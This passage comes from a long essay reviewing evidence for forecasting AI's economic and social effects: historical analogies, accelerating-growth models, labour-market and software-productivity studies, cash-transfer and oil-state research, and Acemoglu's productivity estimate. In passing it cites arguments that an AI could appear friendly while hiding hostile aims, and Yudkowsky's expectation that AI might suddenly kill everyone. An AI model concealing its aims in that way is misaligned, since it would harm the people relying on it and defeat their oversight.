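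They do name one development that would make them more likely to be wrong, AI that improves itself, though they expect outside bottlenecks to remain even then. In September 2025 they thought the field was far from achieving it. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed suggests that it was closer than they thought. The analogy with electric motors doesn't help here, because motors never helped to design better motors. But faster progress in a laboratory is little evidence of how soon a hospital will change its procedures.

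### The nuclear analogy

People who worry more about war and catastrophe than about productivity tend to compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. These works cover the first attempts to control the bomb, rivalry between states, international institutions and treaties, and domestic safety rules.

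Critics of the analogy say the two technologies are too different. AI is software with countless uses, private companies lead its development, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has persuaded governments of the danger. Hatz replies that several uses of the analogy don't require a close match.

One use of historical analogies is to supply concepts. Some strategists have adapted mutual assured destruction into "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which states hold back from a race to superintelligence because their rivals could sabotage the attempt. The borrowed concept also makes it easier to state how the two cases differ. For example, a missile submarine can survive a first strike, so anyone using the AI version has to ask what the equivalent would be for a data centre.

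Nuclear history can also widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations. An international body would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear weapons and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The plan failed, but governments discussed it seriously, so a similar proposal for AI isn't too outlandish to consider.

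Even a policy that doesn't transfer to AI can teach something. Inspectors can account for uranium but would struggle to do the same for copies of a program. Researchers who saw this problem turned to advanced chips, which are physical objects from a few suppliers. As Hatz argues, the comparison was useful here because it showed how AI differs from nuclear technology.

The Baruch Plan's failure is a warning for AI agreements only if they could fail for the same reason. In one reviewed work, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and infer that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. But other works in the review also blame Cold War tension, fears for national sovereignty, secrecy and American domestic politics. If Stalin was determined to have a bomb on any terms, a fairer plan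 would have failed too, and the failure wouldn't show that rivals reject agreements because they are unfair.

Nobody can rerun the 1946 negotiations over nuclear weapons with a fairer plan, so Boudreaux and colleagues add a second case, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. They argue that the superpowers backed the treaty once each was vulnerable to the other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. The two cases together support their explanation better than either does alone, although much else changed in the 22 years between them.

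In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich warns that people who compare AI to nuclear technology often get the nuclear history wrong. A historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, she rejects the simple story that the shock of Hiroshima convinced leaders to stop the spread of the bomb, since several of them thought it couldn't be stopped and the agency opened only in 1957. She also argues that most proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, and that states drew it by negotiation. If so, the two technologies differ less in this respect than critics of the analogy suggest when they say, as they often do, that nuclear technology has a clear line and AI doesn't.

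### How a comparison steers policy

A comparison can influence policy before anyone has checked whether it fits. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 ways of describing AI, including as a brain, a tool, an alien, a weapon and a parrot. Each draws attention to different problems. Someone who sees AI as a product thinks of safety standards and recalls, while someone who sees it as a strategic asset thinks of rival states.

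Maas traces the influence of analogies from research funding to the courts. If data is like oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, but if it is like labour, the people who produce it have a claim to be paid. American law protects websites from liability for what their users post. If judges liken a chatbot to a search engine, it might share some of that protection, but its maker could be liable for every false statement if they decide that it writes its own material.

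The evidence that metaphors change minds is weaker. In a 2011 experiment that Maas describes, people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement than people who read about it as a "virus", but most of the second group recommended law enforcement too. The legal examples show that different comparisons lead to different rules, but not how often people started with the comparison rather than with the rule they wanted. For example, a company that wants protection from lawsuits has an incentive to compare its chatbot to a search engine.

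In the Institute for Law & AI review, Maas asks people to notice when they are using an analogy and to consider what other analogies would imply. Maas doesn't want them to stop using analogies, which may be impossible in legal systems that work from precedent.

### What one past case can support

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett would go further and largely stop using analogies in arguments about AI risk. He objects that people choose them for the picture they evoke. One researcher compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal wasn't a golden retriever. Similarly, people who compare AI training to human evolution could have compared it to how a child learns, which is less alarming. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows an AI could seem friendly and turn out not to be, but he denies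 that it shows this is likely. He wants detailed arguments about how AI works instead of analogies.

Several readers defended analogies. One pointed out that Barnett's own expectation, that AI will fit into society under growing oversight, rested on a "straightforward extrapolation" of trends and not on a detailed model. An analogy at least makes the reasoning visible, so others can attack it. Another reader suggested pairing each analogy with a rival and explaining which fits better and why. That would meet much of Barnett's complaint, because anyone who used the chimpanzee analogy would have to explain why the retriever fits worse. Dogs were bred for thousands of years to live with people, for instance, so the argument would turn to whether AI companies select their models as effectively.

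Barnett's distinction between what could happen and what is likely helps sort the other cases in this dispute. A past case can suggest a mechanism, show that an outcome is possible, or help estimate how likely it is.

A single historical case can suggest a mechanism. Economists got the idea from electrification that reorganisation delays the benefits of a new technology. They can now look for that delay in firms that use AI, but the evidence that it occurs there has to come from those firms.

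One case can also show that something is possible, if the claim stays close to what happened. The spread of factory motors shows that a valuable technology can take more than four decades to be adopted. The Baruch Plan shows that a government with a monopoly on a decisive weapon can offer to give it up, but not that its rivals will accept. Extending the chimpanzee case to software requires a further argument about training.

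For estimating a probability, one case is almost useless. Take the rule for small samples from the previous section, which adds half a case to each side. With s slow technologies among n cases, the probability that the next one is slow is:

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With half a case added to each side, electricity alone gives 1.5 / 2, or 75%. This figure depends on how many cases are added. Adding one to each side, which is just as defensible, gives 67%, and adding five gives 55%. Anyone who makes these estimates also assumes that AI is the same kind of thing as electricity.

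Adding more cases helps only if the selection is fair. Damron notes that steam power also spread slowly, because factory owners had already invested in water power. Adding steam raises the 75% to 83%. Then adding the three precedents that *AI is Not Normal Technology* favors (social media, search engines and smartphones) lowers it to 42%.

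## Extrapolating long records of economic growth

Each of those estimates depends on which technologies somebody chose to count. Records of total economic output don't require that choice, because they include the effects of every invention. But anyone extrapolating from these records has to choose how far back to start, and the result depends largely on that choice.

The US record since 1870 suggests that economic growth will stay steady. Average income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year over that period, as the economist Charles Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived without changing the long-run rate. If that rate continues, average income in 2100 will be a little over four times what it is today.

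The economic record since 10,000 BCE suggests that growth could speed up again. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reports that growth in world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% a year to 0.3%, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. If the next tenfold increase follows the same pattern, the world economy will be growing by 30% a year within a few decades and doubling in less than three years. Davidson calls growth above 30% explosive.

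One of the two records measures income per person in a rich country, and the other measures total world output, which rises with population. Until about 1800 most people lived near subsistence, so growth in world output was mostly growth in population. Using the same measure for both narrows the conflict but doesn't remove it, because growth in income per person also sped up over the centuries in England and France.

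### How a growth curve reaches infinity

In the simplest model of accelerating growth, output Y changes over time according to

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. If b is zero, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. For an economy that now produces Y₀ and is growing at rate g, output after t years is

Y = Y₀ × (1 − bgt)^(−1/b)

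The bracket shrinks to zero after 1/(bg) years, and output is then infinite. With b = 0.5 and growth of 3% a year, this takes 1/(0.5 × 0.03), or 66.7 years:

| Years from now | Output (now = 1) | Growth rate | Output if growth stays at 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3.5% | 1.35 |
| 33 | 4 | 6% | 2.7 |
| 60 | 100 | 30% | 6 |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% | 7.2 |
| 66.7 | Infinite | Infinite | 7.4 |

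After ten years the two economies differ by less than 3%, which ordinary booms and recessions could easily hide.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop describing the real economy before year 66.7. The equation doesn't show when that happens or what follows. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains one way the model could fail. If each generation of AI designs the next and every generation takes at least three months, there can be at most four a year, and a finite number of finite improvements never adds up to infinity. Ord also shows that growth can outrun every exponential without ever becoming infinite, for example if dY/dt = Y log Y. Evidence that growth is accelerating is therefore not evidence that it would become infinite at a particular date.

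### What Hanson, Roodman and Davidson found

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described two million years of world output as a series of exponential curves, each taking over from the last. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. If the next mode speeds up growth by a similar factor, output will double every one to three weeks.

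That estimate rests on two economic transitions, plus an earlier one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. A version with four curves fitted the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% instead of 1.7%, but gave doubling times from under three weeks to four years. The 6.3-year doubling time is also much shorter than any yet observed, since the doubling of world output that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Hanson attributed the gap to a slow transition from farming to industry. In the abstract of the final version, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster growth mode within a century.

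Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead fitted one accelerating curve, with random shocks to represent events such as plagues and wars. Using data from 10,000 BCE to 2019, he estimated b at 0.55. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about 1 in 10⁶⁹. That probability assumes that the equation is right, and the chance that the equation is wrong is far larger.

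Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. In another simulation, he added natural resources that growth used up, and output shot up and then collapsed to almost nothing. He concludes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that the world economy may be less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest, and that it could spike or plunge.

Davidson asked why growth had accelerated and why the acceleration stopped. Doubling the number of factories and workers doubles output. Doubling the quality of technology as well quadruples output, because every factory can use the same idea at once. In poor societies the extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. This loop ended in the richer countries around 1880, when families began having fewer children even though they could afford more. Davidson concludes that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible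 but far from certain, and that stagnation is plausible too.

Some evidence for the loop doesn't depend on fitting a curve. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been isolated from one another and found that their order by population in 10,000 BCE matched their order by technology in 1500. The two orders would match by chance once in 120 times. But the more populous regions were probably also larger, with more plants and animals to domesticate, so population may not have caused the differences in technology.

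### Dates that have already passed

The American historian Henry Adams tried something similar with much less data. In 1904 he noted that world coal output had been doubling about every ten years and proposed a "law of acceleration" for technology in general. Fisher and Severini describe how he extended this law to human thought and in 1909 predicted "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

Adams supposed that each phase of history lasts the square root of the previous phase's length. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next about four, bringing thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran until 2000, the limit would come in about 2025. But the predicted lengths depend on the unit of time. In months, 300 years is 3,600, whose square root is 60, so the electrical phase would last 60 months, or five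 years, instead of 17.

Coal output did not follow Adams's law. Doubling every ten years would have multiplied it by about 4,000 between 1900 and 2020, but it grew roughly tenfold. Adams's calculation gave 1921 before it gave 2025, so the fact that 2025 fell in the middle of an AI boom is little evidence for his method.

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an accelerating curve to 2,000 years of world population data and found that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday, but the curve fitted the data well. The date has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds that a curve of von Foerster's type fits only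 the years from about 1700 to 2000, and that population grew much more slowly before 1700.

Curves fitted to output have had the same problem. The best curve of this type that Hanson could find became infinite in 2004. Roodman's method gave a median date of 2031 when it used only data up to 2000, and 2047 when it used data up to 2019. The predicted date was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

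Ignoring random shocks, Roodman's equation implies that an economy 28 years away from infinite output should be growing by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year. The world economy grew by 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. Growth has been slower than the model predicts since about 1960. It was faster than predicted during the nineteenth century, which suggests that the Industrial Revolution was a break from the earlier trend.

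Davidson replies that the theory predicts the recent slow growth, because more output no longer produces more people. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but accepting it means giving up the extrapolation. If that feedback loop broke around 1880, we can't use the curve to predict what happens next unless something restores the loop, and we need evidence about AI to judge whether AI will do so.

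### How much of the record is guesswork

Historians have some ancient censuses, but much of the early record is an educated guess. Roodman's first figure, $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, is an estimated population of four million multiplied by an assumed subsistence income of $400 per person. To fill gaps before 1500, he assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person falling between 1300 and 1400, although historians think Europeans who survived the Black Death grew richer.

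Roodman tested how much such errors matter by raising or lowering all the old figures, the most ancient by a factor of 2.7 and later ones by less. The median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. It moved further, to 2060, when he added three estimates from before 10,000 BCE and used annual figures after 1950, and to 2175 when he fitted population instead of output.

Better data might not settle the shape of the growth curve. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, argues that productivity rises by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage, like a salary that goes up by £500 every year. On this view, the percentage growth rate slowly declines except when the yearly amount jumps, as it did around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, report that professional forecasts also fit this pattern better than an exponential one. Another jump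 could come, but three past jumps are too few to predict its timing well.

### If machines replace scarce workers

The better argument for explosive growth uses the long record only to support a mechanism. If AI can do people's work, an economy that produces more can build more chips and robots, which then do more work and produce more ideas. More output would again lead to more workers, as it did when extra food allowed people to raise more children. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of this kind and found that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, while automating research alone might not.

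*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent case for explosive growth from AI. In its model, progress in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these effects outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors led to infinite output within six years.

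The main objection is that people will remain necessary for some tasks, and those tasks will hold back the rest. If a house takes one month to design and nine to build, AI that designs it instantly allows only 11% more houses a year. Economists call the slow tasks weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which output rises by 19% when AI takes over all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs.

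In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) add weak links to a model based on American data since 1950. Growth speeds up because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but it reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite, but not until about 2060.

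Jones and Tonetti's estimate draws on more history than the six-year simulation, though they had to ask ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in which years, a step they call heroic. The two models disagree less than they appear to from their headlines. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes when machines take over the last weak links. Davidson and colleagues say that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The dispute is therefore about how quickly machines can take over the tasks that are hardest to hand over. We can't learn this from growth records, because no economy has yet handed over those tasks.

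An acceleration may show up in the record too late to be of much use. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) calculate how many improvements in AI an observer must see to tell accelerating progress from steady progress. If each improvement is 10%, then under their illustrative settings, which aren't a forecast, progress becomes infinite after about 17 months on average. By their formula, an observer who saw every improvement would need about 29 of them to keep the risk of error to 5%, which would take 11 of the 17 months. Statistics on national output would probably show the acceleration even later.

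### What output doesn't measure

While American income per person grew by a steady 2% a year, the share of workers on farms fell from about half to under 2%, women won the vote, and the country fought in two world wars. None of this is visible in the long-run growth rate, so even a correct forecast of 2% growth until 2100 would be weak evidence that work and politics will stay much the same.

A forecast of explosive growth leaves just as many questions about society open. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation would cut workers' share of income, but that wages could rise or fall. Who owned the machines, who could vote to tax them and how people spent their time would depend on laws and institutions that these growth models mostly leave out.

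Growth might also give no warning of a disaster. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's expectation that growth will stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Jones describes a less extreme danger, in which weak links could delay the benefits of AI while bringing forward its risks. An AI that is superhuman at writing software adds little to output while people still do everything else, but a criminal who uses it to attack the financial system needs to break only one link.

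## Studies of present-day societies

Economists can observe weak links before they show up in national statistics by studying workplaces where AI already does some tasks and people do the rest. Other researchers study people who already live without something AI might take away, such as a job or a government that depends on their taxes. These studies record real behaviour, which scenarios and growth models can't do. But they take place in societies where most working-age adults have jobs, and the results may not hold where most don't.

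### Missing jobs

*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. According to the report, the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than if employment had followed its 2005–19 trend. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers say the shortfall comes from workers never being hired rather than from layoffs.

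The 1.5 million figure is the difference between a count of jobs and the number projected from an earlier trend, so it does not show what caused the gap. The researchers themselves mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. The timing gives these explanations some support, because few American firms used AI even months after the decline began.

The report's second comparison, between industries that use a lot of AI and the broader economy, is more informative. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings in those industries was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. Interest rates that affected every industry equally couldn't produce that difference. But some heavy users of AI, such as software companies, also hired unusually many people during the pandemic, so that hiring boom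 could still explain part of the difference.

New graduates seem to have lost the most. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among the graduates most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. But exposure measures what AI could do in a job, not whether the employers who turned these graduates away were using it. The Danish study of young workers showed that exposure and employers' use of AI can differ.

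In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) studied the whole economy, mostly with data up to June 2026. They judged AI's effects on the labour market small and somewhat mixed so far, and found that most firms used AI lightly or not at all. This is consistent with the Census Bureau's result, because graduates in a few subjects make up such a tiny part of the workforce that even a severe loss for them would barely change the national figures.

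### From code to finished software

Programmers leave a dated record of almost everything they do, so researchers can compare the same person before and after adopting AI. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (changes to a program that a developer submits for approval). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

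AI didn't necessarily cause all of that. To separate its effect from everything else that changed at the company, He and colleagues used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer who starts using AI goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 24. The developer's output has grown 1.5-fold and the colleagues' output 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of AI is 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25, a gain of 25%. In the study itself, the preferred estimate was a gain of 46% at April 2026 levels of AI use.

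That estimate assumes that without AI, the adopters would have followed the same path as their colleagues. But developers chose when to start using AI and how much, and someone might start in the same month as a busy new project. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They consider the direction of the effect well supported but its size uncertain, and they call the company close to a best case because it didn't limit spending on AI tools.

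In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, to find out how much of the extra code ends up in finished software. They compared each AI adopter with a developer who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

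| Output per developer | After adoption (before = 1) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards the user. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in the first three months.

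Demirer and colleagues explain this by weak links, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is only 0.25. For illustration, take a single stage at which code and human review have equal weight and both start at 1. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives

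output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of review stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%.

This ceiling exists only while human review is scarce and necessary, so it will lift if AI review turns out to be good enough. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, but that wouldn't reveal faults that take longer to appear. Some of the missing releases may also be late, since code written today may ship weeks or months later (Quartz, 2026).

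The GitHub developers also chose to adopt AI. Demirer and colleagues matched them on earlier activity and ran the same test on coding tools without AI, which makes a false result less likely but can't exclude one. Randomised trials give stronger evidence. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined trials at three companies that gave an AI assistant to a random subset of the 4,867 developers. Those with the assistant completed 26% more tasks (95% confidence interval about 6% to 46%). Because access was random, the researchers can attribute the gain to the assistant. But the assistant was autocomplete, and two newer generations of tools have since overtaken it. Good trials take time to run, so the most trustworthy results are often about AI that people have stopped using.

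Asking workers how AI affects their speed is quicker than measuring it, but can mislead. In a METR trial that Quartz describes, developers believed AI had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer. METR later found some evidence that newer tools speed people up, but considered it unreliable.

### Stand-ins for a future without work

Everyone in these studies either has a job or wants one. To learn what people might do if AI made paid work unnecessary or impossible to find, researchers have to study groups who resemble those people in some way.

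In 2017 David Cesarini and colleagues published a study of Swedish lottery players, among whom chance decided who won and how much. Winners' yearly earnings fell by about 1.1% of the prize and stayed lower for at least ten years. Someone who won a million kronor earned about 11,000 kronor less a year. Most people evidently go on working after a windfall. But the winners' jobs were still there, so the study measures how much people want to work when they have more money and can't show how they would live if nobody wanted to hire them.

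Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter (2009) linked the employment records of workers in Pennsylvania to death records. Among long-serving men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1980s, the death rate was 50 to 100% higher than expected in the following year and still 10 to 15% higher twenty years later. The increase tended to be largest among the men whose earnings fell most. These men lost both their work and their income, whereas a society made rich by AI could replace the income.

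In a trial among Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 745 people to receive paid work, the same amount of money without work, or neither. Paid work improved psychological well-being much more than the money alone, and 66% of those employed were willing to keep working for a time without pay. This is good evidence that work can matter to people for reasons other than income. However, the participants lived in a camp that offered little else to do, and people with schools, clubs and gardens might miss a job less.

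Cash-transfer trials come closer to the universal income that some people propose as a response to AI. In the largest American trial, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. The people who received $1,000 worked one to two fewer hours a week than the comparison group. These recipients were a small minority in towns where most people worked, and their money came from outside those towns. If a government paid everyone, it would have to raise the money, and wages and rents could change.

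The oil state is the usual stand-in for the politics of a society transformed by AI, because its government can fund itself without much labour or tax from its citizens. Michael Ross (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that their governments could buy support, keep taxes low and pay for strong security forces. Accounts of gradual disempowerment by AI rely on a similar mechanism.

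Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected to comparing countries with oil to those without it, because they differ in many other ways. They followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the nineteenth century, and found no sign that reliance on oil made them more authoritarian. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the harm to democracy appears in the same data from about 1980, after governments had taken over oil industries from foreign companies that had kept much of the profit. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil wealth harms democracy when it goes directly to the state, and the equivalent question about AI is whether governments or private companies will collect the income from it.

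Even the richest oil states depend on human labor. Migrants do most of the private-sector work in the Gulf monarchies, people serve in the police and the army, and the customers for the oil earn most of their money by working. A government with AI that could do all this work would depend on its citizens even less than these states do.

### Carrying a result to a new population

The differences between these groups and a future society are differences in external validity, the extent to which a finding holds for people, places or times that nobody studied. Statisticians have a formal way to carry a result over. They divide the people in a study into groups, estimate the effect in each, and weight the estimates by the make-up of the new population:

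effect in the new population = sum over groups of (group's share of the new population × effect in that group)

At the software company, a study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones. If another company does 90% of its work on older code, the formula predicts a gain of 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 44%, or about 15%.

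This works only if the researchers have measured every factor that changes the effect and differs between the two companies. For instance, the newer code also used more modern technology. If the technology made AI more useful there, rather than the code's age, a company with new code in an old programming language should expect much less than 44%. The effect within each group must also be the same at both companies, which may not be true if one has tighter limits on AI spending.

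The formula also needs data on every group in the new population. The second company has old and new code, and the study covered both. A company with no human programmers would fall outside the observed range, so we could not estimate its results by reweighting the data. Extrapolating to it would depend on an assumed curve, as the growth forecasts did.

In the lottery and cash studies, most of a person's neighbours always had jobs, so the studies provide almost no evidence about how people behave when hardly anyone around them works. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied a place with far less employment. This was Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed, leaving about three-quarters of families without anyone in work. The villagers had far more free time but seemed to do less with it. For example, library loans fell by about half.

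Marienthal is useful evidence because being unemployed there no longer set a person apart from the neighbours, and life still got worse. But the villagers were very poor, and they lived in a country where work was the normal way to earn a living. To predict life in a rich society without work, we would need a place where few people worked and nearly everyone was well off. Aristocrats and pensioners partly fit, but aristocrats had servants, and pensioners have usually finished a career.

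### When the rules change

Even a result from the right population can stop holding when the rules change. In the 1960s unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and some economists concluded that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting more inflation. Workers and firms then came to expect the inflation and allowed for it in wages and prices. In the 1970s several countries had both high inflation and high unemployment.

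In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that people's behaviour depends partly on the rules they expect to live under, so a regularity observed under one set of rules is an unreliable guide to what will happen under another. Economists now call this the Lucas critique. Reweighting doesn't solve the problem, because the same people would behave differently under different rules.

Participants in the American cash trial knew that the payments would end after three years. Someone who spread the total of $36,000 over the next 40 years would have an extra $900 a year. A permanent income of $12,000 a year would be about 13 times as large, and would also give people less reason to worry about gaps in their CVs. People on low incomes often can't spread money so evenly, so the real ratio is probably smaller. Still, the fall of one or two working hours a week under the temporary payment may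 be a poor guide to the effect of a permanent one.

Lucas's remedy was to model what people want and what constrains them, then work out how they would respond to new rules. This helps if their wants stay the same. A tax reform probably won't change how much people value free time, but growing up in a society where few adults have ever had a job might change it, and with it the parts of the model that were supposed to stay fixed.

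### How Acemoglu got 0.66%

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known attempt to turn present-day studies into a national forecast. It relies on Hulten's theorem, which implies that if a task accounts for 1% of the economy and becomes 10% cheaper, total productivity rises by about 0.1%. Acemoglu therefore needed to know the share of the economy that AI would affect and the average cost saving there.

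| Input | Value | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of work exposed to AI | 19.9% | Ratings of the tasks that language models of 2023 could speed up |
| Part of it worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | The average of two experiments |
| Labour's share of costs | About 53% | National statistics |

The first two inputs give 0.199 × 0.23, or 4.6% of tasks. The last two give an average cost saving of 14.4%. Multiplying them gives the result:

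0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

This is 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to 0.53%, because the experiments had used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success, and he expected AI to save less on harder ones. He used the weighting formula, but guessed the savings on harder tasks because nobody had studied them.

The first three inputs depended on the AI of the time. In one of the two experiments, customer support staff resolved 14% more problems an hour with an assistant built on a version of GPT-3. In the other, professionals using the original ChatGPT finished short pieces of writing in 40% less time. Neither system could carry out a long task on its own. The remaining input, labour's share of costs, did not depend on what AI could do, but it too might be different in a society transformed by AI.

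Forecasts made this way depend heavily on their inputs. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* contrasts Acemoglu's forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year. Their median estimate was that AI would add 0.68 percentage points a year to productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate.

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tried to account for AI's continuing improvement. In the experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took about 26 minutes on average, either without AI or with one of 13 language models. Each additional year of model progress cut the time by about 8%. Newer models also produced better work on their own, but people using them did not produce better work than people using older models, apparently because they stopped once the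 work was good enough.

Merali projected these gains ten years ahead and put them into Acemoglu's formula:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 ≈ 0.20

That is a 20% rise in productivity, 30 times Acemoglu's figure. Two choices account for much of the difference. First, 1.751 is a productivity gain of 175%, but the formula uses a cost saving, which can't exceed 100%. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour cuts the labour cost of each unit by 1 − 1/2.75, or 64%. Using 64% instead lowers the result to about 7%. Second, Merali left out the 23% filter for profitability, on the assumption that AI will stay cheap to run. Putting it back reduces the 7% to 1.7%.

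The 23% filter came from computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a system built for one job. Renting a general-purpose model costs much less upfront, so the figure for language models is probably higher. It is probably still below 100%, because exposure to AI doesn't guarantee that firms will reorganise around it.

Hulten's theorem is accurate for small savings, but it ignores the weak links that matter once one task becomes far cheaper. If other industries resemble software, where the GitHub results show that 2.8 times as many commits led to 1.3 times as many releases, the formula will overestimate the effect of large task-level gains. It can also underestimate the effect of AI, because it only counts savings on work people already do. Acemoglu left out new kinds of work and scientific discoveries by AI, most of which he didn't expect to matter much within ten years.

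So far the low estimate fits the national figures. Carollo and colleagues found only a small effect on productivity growth, and thought the causes of its recent rise probably predated generative AI. But this, like slow adoption, is weak evidence about whether change will be gradual or late and rapid. Acemoglu estimated the effect over ten years of AI much like that of 2023. His figure can't be used to forecast the effects of AI able to do any office job, because all but one of the inputs would be different.

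### Social science for simulated minds

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagined that engineers could scan human brains in enough detail to run them as software. He called these emulations "ems" and used standard findings, mainly from economics, to work out how they would live. He argued that what we know about people should apply to most ems because they would be copies of human minds.

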